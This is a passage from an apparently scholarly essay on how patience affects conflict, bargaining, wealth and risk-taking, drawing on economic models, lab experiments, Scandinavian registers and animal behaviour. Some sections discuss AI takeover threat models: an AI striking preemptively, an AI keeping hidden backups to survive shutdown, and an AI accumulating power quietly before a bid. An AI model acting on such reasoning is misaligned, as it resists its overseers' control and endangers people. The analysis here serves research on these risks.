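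In the arms example, suppose that trade brings each side 10 extra units per period and that war ends this trade for good. War is then better only when γ is above 0.75, instead of 0.5. If trade brings each side 20 extra units, peace is better however patient they are. The gains from trade cover the whole cost of arming, so removing the rival saves the two sides nothing overall.

Peace would also be better at every γ if war destroyed 40 of the 100 units in every period, not just the first. The argument that patience leads to war therefore depends on war doing mostly temporary damage and bringing lasting benefits. It would not apply to a war that permanently ruined the land or killed much of the workforce.

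Garfinkel and Syropoulos also find that equality between countries does not always help keep the peace. Equal countries gain the most from trade, but they also tend to arm more, so each could save more on arms by defeating the other. When war is only moderately destructive and the two countries' goods are similar, an armed peace is stable only if one country has far more resources than the other. Very unequal countries spend less on arms, and the smaller one lacks the resources to mount a serious challenge.

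McBride and Skaperdas later tested the prediction that a longer shadow of the future leads to more fighting in a laboratory experiment.

### Bargaining between people and AI systems

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein apply this kind of reasoning to AI in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that people and AI systems with conflicting goals would by default be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by permanently disempowering the other. They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, so that both sides could gain from many small exchanges over a long period. These gains would make peace more valuable, as trade does between countries. The proposal would work less well if an AI system could do without human labour, since the system would then lose little by ending the exchanges. The rights would protect people only while courts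 could enforce contracts against the system.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* considers commitment problems more directly. Goldstein expects them to be severe because AI capabilities could increase quickly, and he suggests limiting that increase. In the model of preventive war, people would be the declining side. If their chance of winning a conflict were about to fall from 70 to 40 per cent, they would have reason to strike first at any γ above 0.5, and an AI system that expected this might strike before they did. The two sides might also differ in their ability to recover from defeat. An AI system with hidden backups might return after being shut down, so people would have less to gain by attacking it. People who had permanently lost control would have no comparable way to retaliate, so the AI system would have less reason to hold back.

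## Laboratory experiments that lengthen or shorten the future

Models of rivalry predict that a longer future makes rivals more peaceful if a loser can retaliate, and more warlike if victory removes the loser or one side is about to grow weaker. History is a poor test of these predictions because it is hard to measure how far ahead a government looks. Economists and political scientists have therefore paid students to play conflict games whose expected length the experimenter controls.

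### A random ending as a stand-in for patience

After each round, a computer randomly continues or ends the game. The experimenter sets the chance that the game continues, called the continuation probability, and announces it to the players. At 0.5 a game lasts two rounds on average, and at 0.75 it lasts four.

A chance that the game will end acts like discounting, as a hazard does for a single agent, so a risk-neutral player facing a continuation probability of 0.75 should choose like an agent with γ = 0.75. People hardly discount money over an hour, so their effective discount factor is almost equal to the continuation probability.

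The game has to end at random, because players who know that round four is the last have no punishment to fear in that round and may as well cheat. If they expect each other to cheat in round four, they gain nothing by behaving well in round three, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dal Bó (2005) compared games that ended at random with games of known length that had the same average number of rounds. According to Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Dal Bó found that repetition affected behaviour through the chance of further rounds, not simply because there were more of them.

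This method cannot test whether an agent would seize power to make itself safe, because a random ending stops the game for both players and winning does nothing to prevent it. The horizons are also very short. None of the conflict experiments described here averaged more than four rounds, whereas an agent with γ = 0.99 looks about 100 steps ahead.

### When the loser can hit back

In the earlier example of two countries that can disarm or cheat, keeping the peace becomes worthwhile once the discount factor reaches 2/3. If players with those payoffs work this out and trust each other to do the same, they should cheat when the continuation probability is 0.5 and cooperate when it is 0.75.

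Experiments with the prisoner's dilemma broadly agree that people cooperate more when further interaction is more likely. Dal Bó found this effect, as McBride and Skaperdas (2014) report in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*. Older results were less clear. Tingley reports that small changes to the payoffs produced conflicting results in Roth and Murnighan (1978). Palfrey and Rosenthal (1994) studied contributions to a shared fund and concluded that repeated play does lead to more cooperation, "but not by much". A weak effect is compatible with the folk theorem, under which cooperation is only one of the possible outcomes.

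Lacomba, Lagos and van Winden (2014), in *On the escalation and de-escalation of conflict*, found a similar effect in a game where players could fight over what others had produced. When the same people met repeatedly, they put considerably less effort into taking from one another, because some groups stopped fighting altogether. Peace often came only after heavy fighting, and players first had to make themselves vulnerable and give up the chance to take beaten opponents' resources.

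### When one coin toss settles everything

McBride and Skaperdas tested the opposite prediction, that a longer future leads to more conflict if the loser can never return. The figures here come from an earlier draft of their paper, *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (2009).

Seventy-two students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played in pairs, with 100 points to allocate in every round of a match. Each student chose once per match between "split" and "flip". If both chose to split, each received 50 points per round minus a fee of 30, which represents the cost of staying armed, and so earned 20.

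If either chose to flip, a fair coin toss decided the winner. The winner earned 40 points in the first round, after deductions of 30 for the fee and 30 for damage from the fight, and 100 points in every later round. The loser paid the 30-point fee in the first round and earned nothing afterwards.

| Continuation probability | Expected points from splitting | Expected points from flipping | Share of choices to flip | Share of matches that ended in a coin toss |
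|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 49% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 87% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 92% |

A risk-neutral player does better by flipping if the continuation probability is above one third. The students followed this prediction fairly well. In single-round matches, only about a quarter of choices were to flip, but about half of the matches ended in a coin toss because either player could start the fight alone.

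Lengthening the future from two expected rounds to four raised the average gain of flipping from 15 points to 75, but the share of flips rose only from 63 to 66 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of match length also depended on the order of the games. In the session that began with single-round matches, the share of flips rose from 22 per cent in the shortest matches to 73 per cent in the longest. In the session that began with the longest matches, the share ranged only from 35 to 57 per cent.

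Of the 72 students, 39 flipped more often in both kinds of longer match than in single-round matches. Five never flipped, three always did, and four flipped most often in single-round matches. After the experiment, McBride and Skaperdas asked the students whether a higher continuation probability had made them more likely to flip, and why. Two thirds of those who said yes and gave a reason had behaved as predicted, compared with a fifth of the rest. Understanding the game seems to have influenced the students' choices, although some may have come up with a reason only when asked.

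These results are good evidence that people can see the value of a lasting victory. They are weaker evidence about aggression, because flipping the coin raised the partner's expected earnings too. At 0.75, each player could expect 155 points from the coin toss and only 80 from peace. The neutral labels also didn't present flipping as war.

The size of the fee also matters. Peace used up 60 of the 100 points in every round, which made it a poor choice in a long match. With a fee of 10 points instead of 30, flipping would be better only if the continuation probability was above 0.6, and with a fee of 5, only if it was above 0.75. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a long future favours conflict when peace uses up a large share of the points and victory is final.

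### Fighting before growing weaker

Tingley's experiment tests the reasoning behind preventive war, in which a side attacks because it will soon be weaker. In each round, one student proposed how to divide a dollar and another accepted or refused. A refusal cost both players 20 cents and led to a lottery, whose winner received the whole dollar in that round and every later one.

The responder had a 70 per cent chance of winning the lottery in the first round and a 30 per cent chance in each later round. A responder who accepted the first offer could therefore expect much worse offers later.

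If the continuation probability is 0.7, refusing at once is worth about $2.13 to the responder. Accepting is worth only about $1.56 even if the proposer offers the whole dollar in the first round, because the proposer needs to offer just 24 cents in each later round. The responder should therefore refuse any first offer. If the probability is 0.3, refusing is worth 80 cents, and a first offer of 73 cents or more is enough to prevent it. With these payoffs, no first offer is enough to prevent refusal once the continuation probability rises above 0.5.

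Tingley recruited 72 students and assigned half to each continuation probability. Every student played against all 11 others in the session, then played them all again.

| First offers | Refused at 0.3 | Refused at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All offers, first time through | 55% | 54% |
| All offers, second time through | 51% | 63% |
| Offers of at least 70 cents, first time through | 24% | 43% |
| Offers of at least 70 cents, second time through | 35% | 61% |

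Across all offers, the longer future made no difference the first time through. The second time, refusal rates differed by 12 percentage points in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 per cent of the time. With both times combined, the refusal rates were 53 and 58 per cent, a difference too small to rule out chance.

The results are much clearer for generous offers. In the shorter game, proposers offered an average of only 56 cents the first time through and 63 cents the second, well below the 73 cents that should have satisfied the responder, so many refusals in that game were sensible. Among offers of at least 70 cents, nearly all of which should have been acceptable in the shorter game, responders refused far more often when the future was longer.

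Even so, neither group behaved as the model predicts. With the longer future, experienced responders accepted about two fifths of the generous offers, though refusing was worth more. Tingley suggests that experience brings people closer to the prediction, and also ran the longer game with students in a game theory class. Those who had already heard a lecture on repeated games refused 9 percentage points more often, but the margin of error ran from 5 points less often to 25 points more often, so this result adds little evidence.

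### When weapons make a fight more destructive

In McBride and Skaperdas's game, a fight did the same damage whatever the players spent on arms. Smith, Houser and colleagues changed this in *The Costs of Conflict*, an experiment with 108 students at George Mason University. Each student bought between zero and five units of arms, saw how many the other player had bought, and then chose to cooperate or fight. Players who cooperated split 100 units of experimental money each round in proportion to their arms, and paid for those arms every round. Players who fought paid for their arms only once, and their arms determined their chances of winning everything that was left.

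In one version, a fight destroyed 10 of the 100 units in every round. In the other, a fight destroyed 10 units for each unit of arms that either player had bought. Students chose to fight 72 per cent of the time in the first version and 37.5 per cent in the second.

To see why, suppose each player buys three units of arms at a price of 10 each and the match lasts four rounds, which is the average length at a continuation probability of 0.75, the value Smith and colleagues used throughout. Peace earns each player 80. Fighting earns 150 on average if it destroys 10 units per round, but only 50 if it destroys 60.

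That comparison also shows that linking damage to arms made fights far more destructive overall, so the students may have been responding to the amount of damage rather than the link. Either way, the result supports the earlier point that lasting damage gives patient rivals less reason to fight.

The payoffs used by Smith and colleagues imply that a longer future gives no extra reason to fight when each unit of arms costs 10 and destroys 10. Fighting removes the need to stay armed, but the saving equals the lasting damage. Peace is therefore better by exactly one round's spending on arms, whether the match lasts two rounds or 200. Smith and colleagues did not test this by varying the length of the future.

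If each unit of arms costs 30 and still destroys 10, staying armed costs more than the damage from fighting. With one unit each, peace earns 20 and fighting earns 10 in a single round, but over four rounds peace earns 80 and fighting earns 130. In this version, students chose to fight 55 per cent of the time, compared with 37.5 per cent when arms were cheap.

### Losing without being ruined

The argument that patience makes agents cautious concerns losses from which they cannot recover, and players in these games could not suffer one. In most of McBride and Skaperdas's sessions, 40 points were worth a dollar, so the loser of a coin toss paid 75 cents and missed the rest of that match. A few minutes later, that student began a new match with a new partner and the same prospects as everyone else.

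The chance to play again also makes gambling safer. A student who chose the coin toss in four matches had only a one in sixteen chance of losing all four. McBride and Skaperdas gave the students 240 points to start with so that nobody would go bankrupt, and nobody came close. Smith and colleagues rounded any negative earnings from a match up to zero. They had to do this in about 30 per cent of cases when arms were expensive, and they accept that the rounding may have encouraged some students to fight.

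These protections are fair to the students, but they remove much of the reason for caution. An experiment closer to Agar's argument about longevity would send students home after a failed gamble. A student with ten matches left would then have more to lose than a student with one left, and an experimenter could see whether that made the student refuse the gamble.

Using students as subjects is less of a problem for the direction of these effects than for their size. Tingley acknowledges that political leaders might behave differently, but sees no clear reason why a longer future would push them the opposite way. That is plausible for a simple bargaining game. But a leader who could lose office or be killed would face a risk that the games left out, and that risk could change the direction of the effects as well as their size.

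### Patience that wins a larger share without a fight

Changing the continuation probability changes how long a game is expected to last, but it doesn't make participants more willing to wait. Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024), in *Patience Is Power*, came closer to testing patience itself by making people wait for real money.

Their experiment is based on a bargaining model by the economist Ariel Rubinstein (1982). Two players take turns to propose how to share a sum, and every refusal delays payment. A proposer has to offer the other player just enough to make accepting as good as refusing and making a counter-offer. If the players' discount factors per round are γ₁ and γ₂, and both value money in proportion to its amount, the first proposer's share is

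(1−γ₂)/(1−γ₁γ₂)

If both discount factors are 0.8, the proposer gets about 56 per cent. If the proposer's factor rises to 0.95 and the other player's stays at 0.8, the proposer gets about 83 per cent. The more patient player gains because the other knows that this player loses less by refusing an offer and waiting.

Kim and colleagues recruited 348 students at the University of California, Irvine, who bargained in pairs over $50. All the bargaining took place in one session, but each refusal delayed one player's eventual payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. Each refusal also carried a 25 per cent chance that the game would end and both would get nothing. The shorter delay made a student act like a more patient person, so the researchers didn't need to find students who were patient by nature.

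The students with weekly delays opened by demanding 54.1 per cent on average, and those with monthly delays demanded 52.1 per cent. The difference is statistically significant but worth only a dollar. About half of all opening proposals were equal splits, which suggests that a sense of fairness limited how much students could gain from patience.

The predicted advantage was modest because both players faced the same risk that the game would end. Suppose each week of delay reduces the value of money by 1 per cent. The discount factors per round, including the 25 per cent risk of the game ending, are about 0.74 for the weekly player and 0.72 for the monthly one. Rubinstein's formula gives the weekly player 60 per cent as first proposer and the monthly player 55 per cent, a gap of about 5 percentage points, whereas Kim and colleagues observed a gap of 2.

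The advantage also depended on whether anyone could be paid immediately. When Kim and colleagues delayed every payment by an extra week, both kinds of player demanded 53.2 per cent on average. In another version, each refusal delayed both players' payments by a week, but one player always had to wait an additional week. With a constant discount factor, that additional week would make no difference, but the players who had to wait demanded 53.3 per cent and their opponents 51.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to present bias, an extra preference for immediate rewards. A player who can be paid today is eager to settle, and an opponent who has to wait anyway may take advantage of that.

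Bargaining of this kind is a safer way to gain power than a coin toss or a lottery. Players accepted about three quarters of opening proposals, and about nine in ten games ended in agreement. A player who can wait may therefore get more because the other side knows they can wait, without taking the risk of refusing an offer. In the terms used for single agents, this is closer to accumulating power than to grabbing it.

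Kim and colleagues report that Heggedal and McKay (2024) repeated the comparison of weekly and monthly delays without the random ending, using deadlines of two or three rounds, and got similar results. But when Manzini (2001) measured students' patience and told proposers how patient their opponents were, the proposers' opening offers had almost no relation to that information. Kim and colleagues also measured the patience of some of their own students. It was related to bargaining behaviour in the expected direction, but almost none of the relationships were statistically significant. Players' knowledge of each other's delays seems to have affected their behaviour more than their measured patience did.

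### Why the experiments point in different directions

| Experiment | Can a player remove the rival? | Does relative strength shift? | What happened when the future grew longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó's prisoner's dilemma | No | No | More cooperation |
| McBride and Skaperdas | Yes | Only through victory | Choices to fight rose from 27% to 63% and 66% |
| Tingley | Yes | Yes, the responder's odds fall from 70% to 30% | Refusals rose from 51% to 63% the second time through |
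| Smith and colleagues | Yes | Only through victory | Not tested, as the continuation probability was always 0.75 |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No | Not tested, but the side with shorter delays demanded slightly more |

McBride and Skaperdas used the same three continuation probabilities as Dal Bó, so a difference in the length of the future doesn't explain their opposite results. The results fit the theory that the effect of patience depends on whether the loser can retaliate.

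Other differences between the two games could also explain the result. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, players choose again in every round and can punish each other, whereas McBride and Skaperdas's students chose only once per match. Peace in their game also used up 60 points in every round, and cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma has no similar recurring loss.

A better test would change only whether the loser can come back. Players would choose again in each round, and in some matches a defeated player would have an announced chance of returning. The condition γ(1+r) > 1 from the model by Caro-Burnett and colleagues suggests setting that chance, r, above one third when the continuation probability, γ, is 0.75. If the theory is right, longer matches should produce more fighting when losers never return, and could produce less when they return often enough.

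## Do patient people gain more wealth and power, and take fewer risks?

Laboratory experiments can't run long enough to show whether patience makes people wealthy over decades. Economists in Denmark and Sweden have instead measured people's patience and looked up the same people's wealth, earnings or criminal convictions in government registers.

### How researchers measure patience

Most tests of patience offer people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later. Epper, Fehr and colleagues (2020), in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality*, gave 3,620 Danes, aged 37 on average, ten blocks of points, each worth 25 kroner (about $4) if paid in eight weeks. Participants could delay any number of blocks by another eight weeks to earn between 5 and 25 per cent more on each, depending on the question. A person's patience score was the average share of blocks they delayed over five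 such questions. At the end, each participant spun a wheel to select one of their choices from the whole experiment, and the researchers paid them real money for it.

Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*, measured the patience of 80,000 people in 76 countries. They used hypothetical choices because real payments are too expensive for a worldwide survey. Interviewers asked whether people would prefer a sum today or a larger one in 12 months, and raised or lowered the later sum after each answer. Five answers place a person on a scale with 32 levels. The final score combines this result with people's own rating of how willing they are to give something up today to benefit more in the future. The choices count for 71 per cent of the score because this weighting best predicted behaviour in experiments with real money.

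*Time preferences and lifetime outcomes* (Golsteyn, Grönqvist and Lindahl, 2013) relies mainly on a single question, but follows the people who answered it for more than three decades. In 1966, researchers asked 13-year-olds across Stockholm whether they would choose a sum now, worth about $130 in today's money, or ten times as much in five years. Of these children, 11,907 gave usable answers.

The two Scandinavian tests separate very impatient people from the rest, but they can't distinguish patient people from extremely patient ones. A child who finds the two sums equally good has a discount factor (γ) of about 0.63 per year, which means an effective horizon of less than three years. In the Danish test, anyone who values money in proportion to its amount and has a γ above about 0.73 per year should move every block, and nearly a fifth of participants did. Someone with γ = 0.9 would get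 the same score as someone with γ = 0.999, although many of the effects that theory predicts appear only between those values.

The answers also reflect more than patience, since people may take the smaller sum because they doubt that the larger one will be paid or because they need the money now. Taken literally, the Danes' choices imply that they discount the future by 39 to 51 per cent a year on average, and people who did that would hardly save for retirement. Epper and colleagues think that participants treat the experiment's money separately from the rest of their finances. The scores are therefore better for ranking people by patience than for estimating anyone's γ.

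### Patience and wealth in Denmark

Epper and colleagues measured participants' wealth using data that Danish banks, employers and mortgage lenders report to the tax authorities, rather than asking participants. They ranked each participant's wealth against that of others born in the same year. From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third consistently ranked 6 to 7 percentiles higher on average than the least patient third. In 2015, this gap was about as large as the gap between the most and least educated thirds, and about half as large as the gap between people with the richest and poorest parents.

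People with the highest patience scores ranked 11.4 percentiles above those with the lowest. Patient people also tend to have more education and higher incomes, which could explain some of this gap. After Epper and colleagues controlled for 70 variables, including education, income, school grades and parents' wealth, a gap of 8.5 percentiles remained. The simplest explanation is that patient people save more, although unmeasured differences could also contribute.

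Attitudes to gambling mattered much less. With patience and the other factors held constant, the most risk-averse participants ranked 2.5 percentiles above the least risk-averse, a difference well within the margin of error. This fits the distinction between accumulation and grabs, because saving requires waiting but little gambling.

Among people whose cash and other liquid assets were worth less than a month's income, patience had no detectable relation to wealth. Among everyone else, the wealth gap between more and less patient people was 11.1 percentiles. Epper and colleagues explain that very impatient people borrow until nobody will lend them more, so even greater impatience cannot make them poorer.

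Only 13 per cent of the people invited completed the experiment. They were similar to other Danes of their age in income and education, but they may have differed in patience from the people who ignored the invitation.

### Why the most patient household could end up with everything

In 1928, the mathematician Frank Ramsey suggested that a society whose members differed in patience would eventually divide into a thrifty class that was rich and a spendthrift class that lived at subsistence level. The economist Robert Becker proved a version of this in 1980. In his model, households live forever, or care about their descendants as much as themselves, and cannot borrow against future wages. In the long run, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages alone.

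The result depends on how saving affects the interest rate, r. A household wants to save more if γ(1+r) is above 1, because the interest then more than makes up for the delay. As households save, capital becomes more plentiful and its return falls, which lowers r. It stops falling when γ(1+r) equals 1 for the most patient household, which then has no reason to save more or less.

If the most patient household has γ = 0.97 per year, the interest rate settles at about 3.1 per cent. For a household with γ = 0.95, γ(1+r) is then about 0.98, so it prefers to spend some of its wealth now and keeps doing so until it has none left. A household with γ = 0.969 would also run out, but much more slowly. Wealth in this model therefore depends on being more patient than everyone else.

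The Danish data match the direction of this prediction but are far from its extreme form. The wealth gap between patient and impatient people widens gradually from age 18 to 40, as we would expect if saving causes it. But differences in patience on their own account for only about 1 per cent of the variation in wealth rank. Real people die, inherit money and lose jobs, and the test measures their patience imperfectly. Becker's result also describes a state that an economy might take centuries to reach, whereas Epper and colleagues studied people in their thirties and early forties.

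Epper and colleagues instead use a weaker prediction, from a model with finite lives. If two people have the same lifetime resources and differ only in patience, the more patient one will have more wealth at every age but will not always save more. Patient people spend less when young and more when old, so late in life they may draw down their wealth faster than impatient people, who have less left to spend.

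### What an answer at thirteen predicted

Golsteyn and colleagues found that the children who preferred to wait later did better at school. They were 5 percentage points more likely to finish a university degree, and between the ages of 37 and 48 they earned about 7 per cent more than the others. These comparisons adjust for the parents' education and income.

*Time Preferences and Criminal Behavior* (Åkerlund, Golsteyn and colleagues, 2014) used the same survey to study convictions among 6,749 of the boys. Of these, 29 per cent were convicted of at least one crime between the ages of 15 and 31. The table compares each group of children with those who were certain they would take the money at once.

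| Answer at 13 | Earnings at 47, men and women | Chance of a conviction by 31, men |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly the money now | baseline | baseline |
| Probably the money now | 10% higher | 10 points lower |
| Cannot choose | 10% higher | 7 points lower |
| Probably the larger sum later | 11% higher | 9 points lower |
| Certainly the larger sum later | 11% higher | 9 points lower |

Almost all of the difference is between the first group, about 6 per cent of the children, and everyone else. Children who would probably have taken the money at once did nearly as well in later life as those who were certain they would wait. So the Swedish results mostly show that extreme impatience goes with lower earnings and more crime. They give little reason to think that a fairly patient person would gain much by becoming very patient.

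### Risks with a delayed cost

Men who as boys had been certain they would wait were less likely to have a conviction than the baseline group, by about a third of the average rate. This link was about a third as strong as the link between intelligence and crime. It was clearest for property crime, and fell from 9 to 5 percentage points once Åkerlund and colleagues accounted for years of education. Patience seems to have kept some boys out of crime partly because it led them to stay in school longer.

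*Preferences predict who commits crime among young men*, by Epper, Fehr and colleagues, tested patience and risk tolerance separately. The researchers paid 2,254 men in Denmark, aged 18 and 19, for choices about delays and choices about gambles, then checked their criminal records. About 13 per cent had a conviction for an offence committed between the ages of 15 and 20. With grades, self-control, family background and the other preferences held constant, the most impatient men were 5 percentage points more likely to have a conviction than the most patient, and the most risk-tolerant were 8 points more likely than the most risk-averse. For offences at 19 and 20 alone, the gap for impatience shrank to 2 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the link with risk tolerance remained.

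Studies of offenders and potential offenders are less consistent. *Value preference in forensic population* reviews two that followed men over time. Patience did not predict new crimes over the next 14 months among 213 men on parole with drug or alcohol problems, but it did predict crime among 411 men in England followed from age 18 to 56. In the Swedish data, patience predicted whether a man had any conviction much better than it predicted how many crimes he committed. This may explain the difference, since all of the men on parole had already offended.

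Patient people also seem to avoid some health risks. In Golsteyn and colleagues' data, the children who preferred to wait were about 1 percentage point less likely to die before 50, although the evidence is weak. *The Predictive Value of Impulsivity and Risk-Taking Measures for Substance Use* cites two meta-analyses that both found that people with drug or alcohol problems discount the future slightly more steeply than others.

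The simplest explanation for these findings is that patient people give more weight to delayed harm, though the findings fit equally well with the claim that patient people are cautious because they have more to lose. Suppose a theft brings 10 units now and a one in five chance of a punishment worth 60 units in two years. The average punishment is 12 units, which is worth 9.7 now to someone with γ = 0.9 per year and 11.8 to someone with γ = 0.99, so only the impatient person should steal. They choose differently because the punishment comes later than the gain, and they would still do so if the thief were certain to lose 12 units after two years. Drinking and smoking also bring pleasure now and harm later. In a bid for lasting power, the danger comes first and most of the benefit later, so we cannot use crime records to predict whether patient people would avoid it.

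### Patience and gambling across 76 countries

Testing whether patient people dislike risk itself requires gambles whose gains and losses arrive at the same time. Falk and colleagues asked people to choose between a sure payment and an even chance of a larger payment or nothing, and asked how willing they were to take risks in general. Across the 76 countries, average patience and average willingness to take risks had a correlation of 0.23 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Average willingness to take risks tended to be slightly higher in more patient countries, the opposite of what one might expect from the argument for caution.

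The correlation is weak, however, and the regions do not follow a single pattern. People in the United States, Canada and Australia were much more patient than the world average and a little more willing to take risks. Western Europeans were also more patient than average but slightly less willing to take risks. People in sub-Saharan Africa were less patient than average and the most willing to take risks.

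A correlation between countries may also not hold between people. Becker, Borner and colleagues have since assembled a larger set of surveys in *The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences*. According to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, by 190researchblog, they find that richer people within a country are often more willing to take risks, while people in richer countries are often less willing on average. The relation between patience and risk-taking could also differ within and between countries.

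Patience and willingness to take risks may also share a cause. Falk and colleagues found that people who rated themselves as good at mathematics were both more patient and more willing to take risks, and that women were on average less patient and less willing to take risks than men. Since these gambles involve no delay, a common cause of this kind is more likely to explain the link than any direct effect of patience. The answers also do not show how patient people would respond to a risk of ruin, because nobody could lose money in these imaginary gambles.

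The link between patience and national wealth is much clearer. Falk and colleagues found that countries with higher average patience have higher income per person, and that this link is stronger than the better-known one between income and trust. *The Correlation Between Patience and Economic Development* (Opalo, 2015) quotes an analysis that finds the same pattern within countries. Regions with more patient people have higher incomes and more years of education, and so do more patient individuals within a region.

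### Does wealth or power make people patient?

All of these links could partly run in the other direction. For example, someone who needs medicine today should take the smaller sum now, however much they care about next year. Epper and colleagues cite work by Dean and Sautmann suggesting that sudden income changes can alter how impatient people in a developing country appear in such tests.

The timing of the surveys suggests that this is not the whole explanation. The Swedish children were 13 when they answered, long before they had earnings of their own. Epper and colleagues also used a survey in which 2,548 Danes aged 18 to 21 answered a question about patience. The more patient ones were richer some thirty years later.

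Children can still inherit both patience and advantages from their parents. In Stockholm, children with better-educated parents were more willing to wait. But parents' education and income explain little of the earnings gap, which rose only from about 7 to 8 per cent when Golsteyn and colleagues stopped adjusting for them. They also compared twins, who share a home and many or all of their genes. The more patient twin earned about 30 per cent more in middle age, but with only 117 pairs, the true difference could be anything from a fifth less to more than twice as much.

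Education may itself make people more patient. Åkerlund and colleagues cite a study by Perez-Arce of applicants to a college in Mexico that admitted students at random. Those who got a place became more patient than those who did not, and because admission was random, their earlier character cannot explain the difference.

Power could have a similar effect. In *Power and Reduced Temporal Discounting* (2013), Priyanka Joshi and Nathanael Fast assigned people to high-power or low-power roles, and found that those with power were less inclined to take a smaller reward sooner instead of a larger one later. They argue that power makes people feel more connected to their future selves. People who felt more powerful at work had also saved more money. The role experiment is better evidence than the savings finding because the researchers decided who had power, but holding a role briefly is very different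 from a career in charge of others. In two further experiments, Joshi and Fast only prompted people to think about power, and many social psychology results from this method have failed to replicate.

If patience brings wealth or power, and these in turn make people more patient, small early differences between people could grow over a lifetime. The correlation between patience and wealth would then overstate the effect of patience alone.

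### The wish for power

Wealth is a form of power, so the Danish results are evidence that patient people gain somewhat more of it. But a large pension gives no authority over anyone, and people save for reasons such as old age or their children. The Scandinavian studies did not measure whether participants held authority over others or wanted it.

People who run companies do have such authority. In *Managerial Attitudes and Corporate Actions* (2013), John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Manju Puri gave psychological tests to senior executives and found that chief executives were more willing to take risks than the general public. Reaching the top may require gambles, but this finding doesn't show that gambling is a good way to get there, because the sample leaves out everyone whose gambles failed. Samples of politicians have the same problem, and politicians' answers may also depend on how long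 they expect to stay in office.

A link between impatience and the "dark triad" of personality traits, which are narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for one's own ends), would be hard to interpret. Questionnaires for psychopathy usually include questions about impulsive behaviour, so they partly measure impatience. Machiavellian people, however, may plan their manipulation far ahead. A combined score for all three traits could therefore correlate with impatience even if the people most interested in power were patient.

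In Falk and colleagues' survey, people in countries with more armed conflict said they were more willing to take revenge. Countries where people were more willing to take revenge were also slightly more patient on average, with a correlation of 0.26. Both correlations are weak enough that patience and conflict could be unrelated or even negatively related, so these results don't show that patient countries fight more.

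A more direct test would measure patience with real delayed payments and then let participants buy authority, such as the right to decide what other people earn in later sessions. Some participants could buy it in small, safe instalments, to test whether patient people want power more. Others could get it only through a gamble that might cost them everything they had earned, to test whether patient people would take that risk for power.

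## Short and long expected futures: animals, people and rulers

Researchers have compared animals that can expect many more offspring with animals that can expect few, districts where people live long with districts where they die young, and secure rulers with rulers who may soon lose office. These groups differ in how much future they can expect, which isn't the same as patience, since a very patient person may still have little time left. But a high chance of dying acts much like a low discount factor, so researchers can use these comparisons to test whether a longer future makes agents more careful and whether it leads them to gather more power.

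### Why an animal with more offspring to come should be careful

Biologists measure an animal's future by the number of offspring it can still expect. Colin Clark (1994) treated these expected offspring as an asset and argued that an animal with more of them should take fewer risks with its life. He called this the asset-protection principle. Reinhardt (2002), in *Asset protection in juvenile salmon*, predicts from Clark's model that animals should avoid predators more as they build up assets, and should generally accept more danger later in the feeding season.

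Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2007), in *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities*, use the principle to explain why some animals are consistently bolder than others of the same species. In their model, an animal can breed in two successive years. A superficial explorer settles for a poor food source and breeds in both years. A thorough explorer gives up breeding in the first year to find a rich food source for the second. Both strategies persist because each becomes less rewarding as more animals adopt it.

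When the two are in balance, superficial and thorough explorers both average one surviving offspring over their lifetimes. A superficial explorer averages half an offspring in each of the two years, while a thorough explorer has none in the first year and averages one in the second. Between the two years, the thorough explorer therefore has twice as many expected offspring to lose.

Suppose both then meet a predator while feeding. In the version of the model in Wolf's thesis (2009), a bold animal gains enough food for an extra 0.1 offspring but has a 10 per cent chance of dying. The superficial explorer should be bold, because it can expect 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 offspring if it is bold and 0.5 if it hides. The thorough explorer should hide, because it can expect 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 offspring if it is bold and 1 if it hides.

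The same reasoning applies to fights over food. If two aggressive animals meet, one wins food worth 0.1 offspring and the other has a 50 per cent chance of dying. Aggression is then worthwhile for a superficial explorer if fewer than 40 per cent of its opponents are aggressive, and for a thorough explorer only if fewer than 20 per cent are. About a third of the animals in the model are superficial explorers, which is between these two thresholds, so they should fight and the thorough explorers should give way. When Wolf and his co-authors simulated hundreds of thousands of generations, the superficial explorers became both bold and aggressive and the thorough explorers became neither, although each animal could have evolved to be bold in one situation and timid in another.

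The result depends on boldness bringing a single bonus of the same size to every animal. If boldness instead raised all of an animal's future breeding by 20 per cent, it would be worth 0.54 to the superficial explorer, against 0.5 for caution, and 1.08 to the thorough one, against 1. Both should then be bold. An animal fighting for a high rank that it would keep for several breeding seasons may be closer to this second case. Asset protection therefore explains caution about a meal better than caution about a bid for lasting power, for the same reason that a long future discourages a trip to the cinema but not necessarily a coup.

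### Do the differences last?

McElreath (2007), in *Evolution of animal personalities*, objects that asset protection should make animals more alike over time. Animals with few assets take risks, and those that survive may acquire assets worth protecting, while animals with many assets take few risks and gain little. After enough fights, a successful fighter should have so much to lose that it stops fighting.

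McElreath's animals take risks early and protect their gains later, because they start with little to lose and waiting doesn't improve their odds. Yampolskiy's imagined AI system does the reverse, accumulating quietly until its odds are good and then taking the risk.

Wolf and his co-authors reply that an animal builds up no assets if it spends its winnings on breeding at once, so its successes need not make it cautious. Animals also make choices about growth and breeding throughout their lives, which can create new differences between them. They accept that behaviour sometimes changes as McElreath expects. Hover wasps, for example, become more cautious once they are close to becoming their group's breeder, and young people who live riskily often become more careful when they have more to lose.

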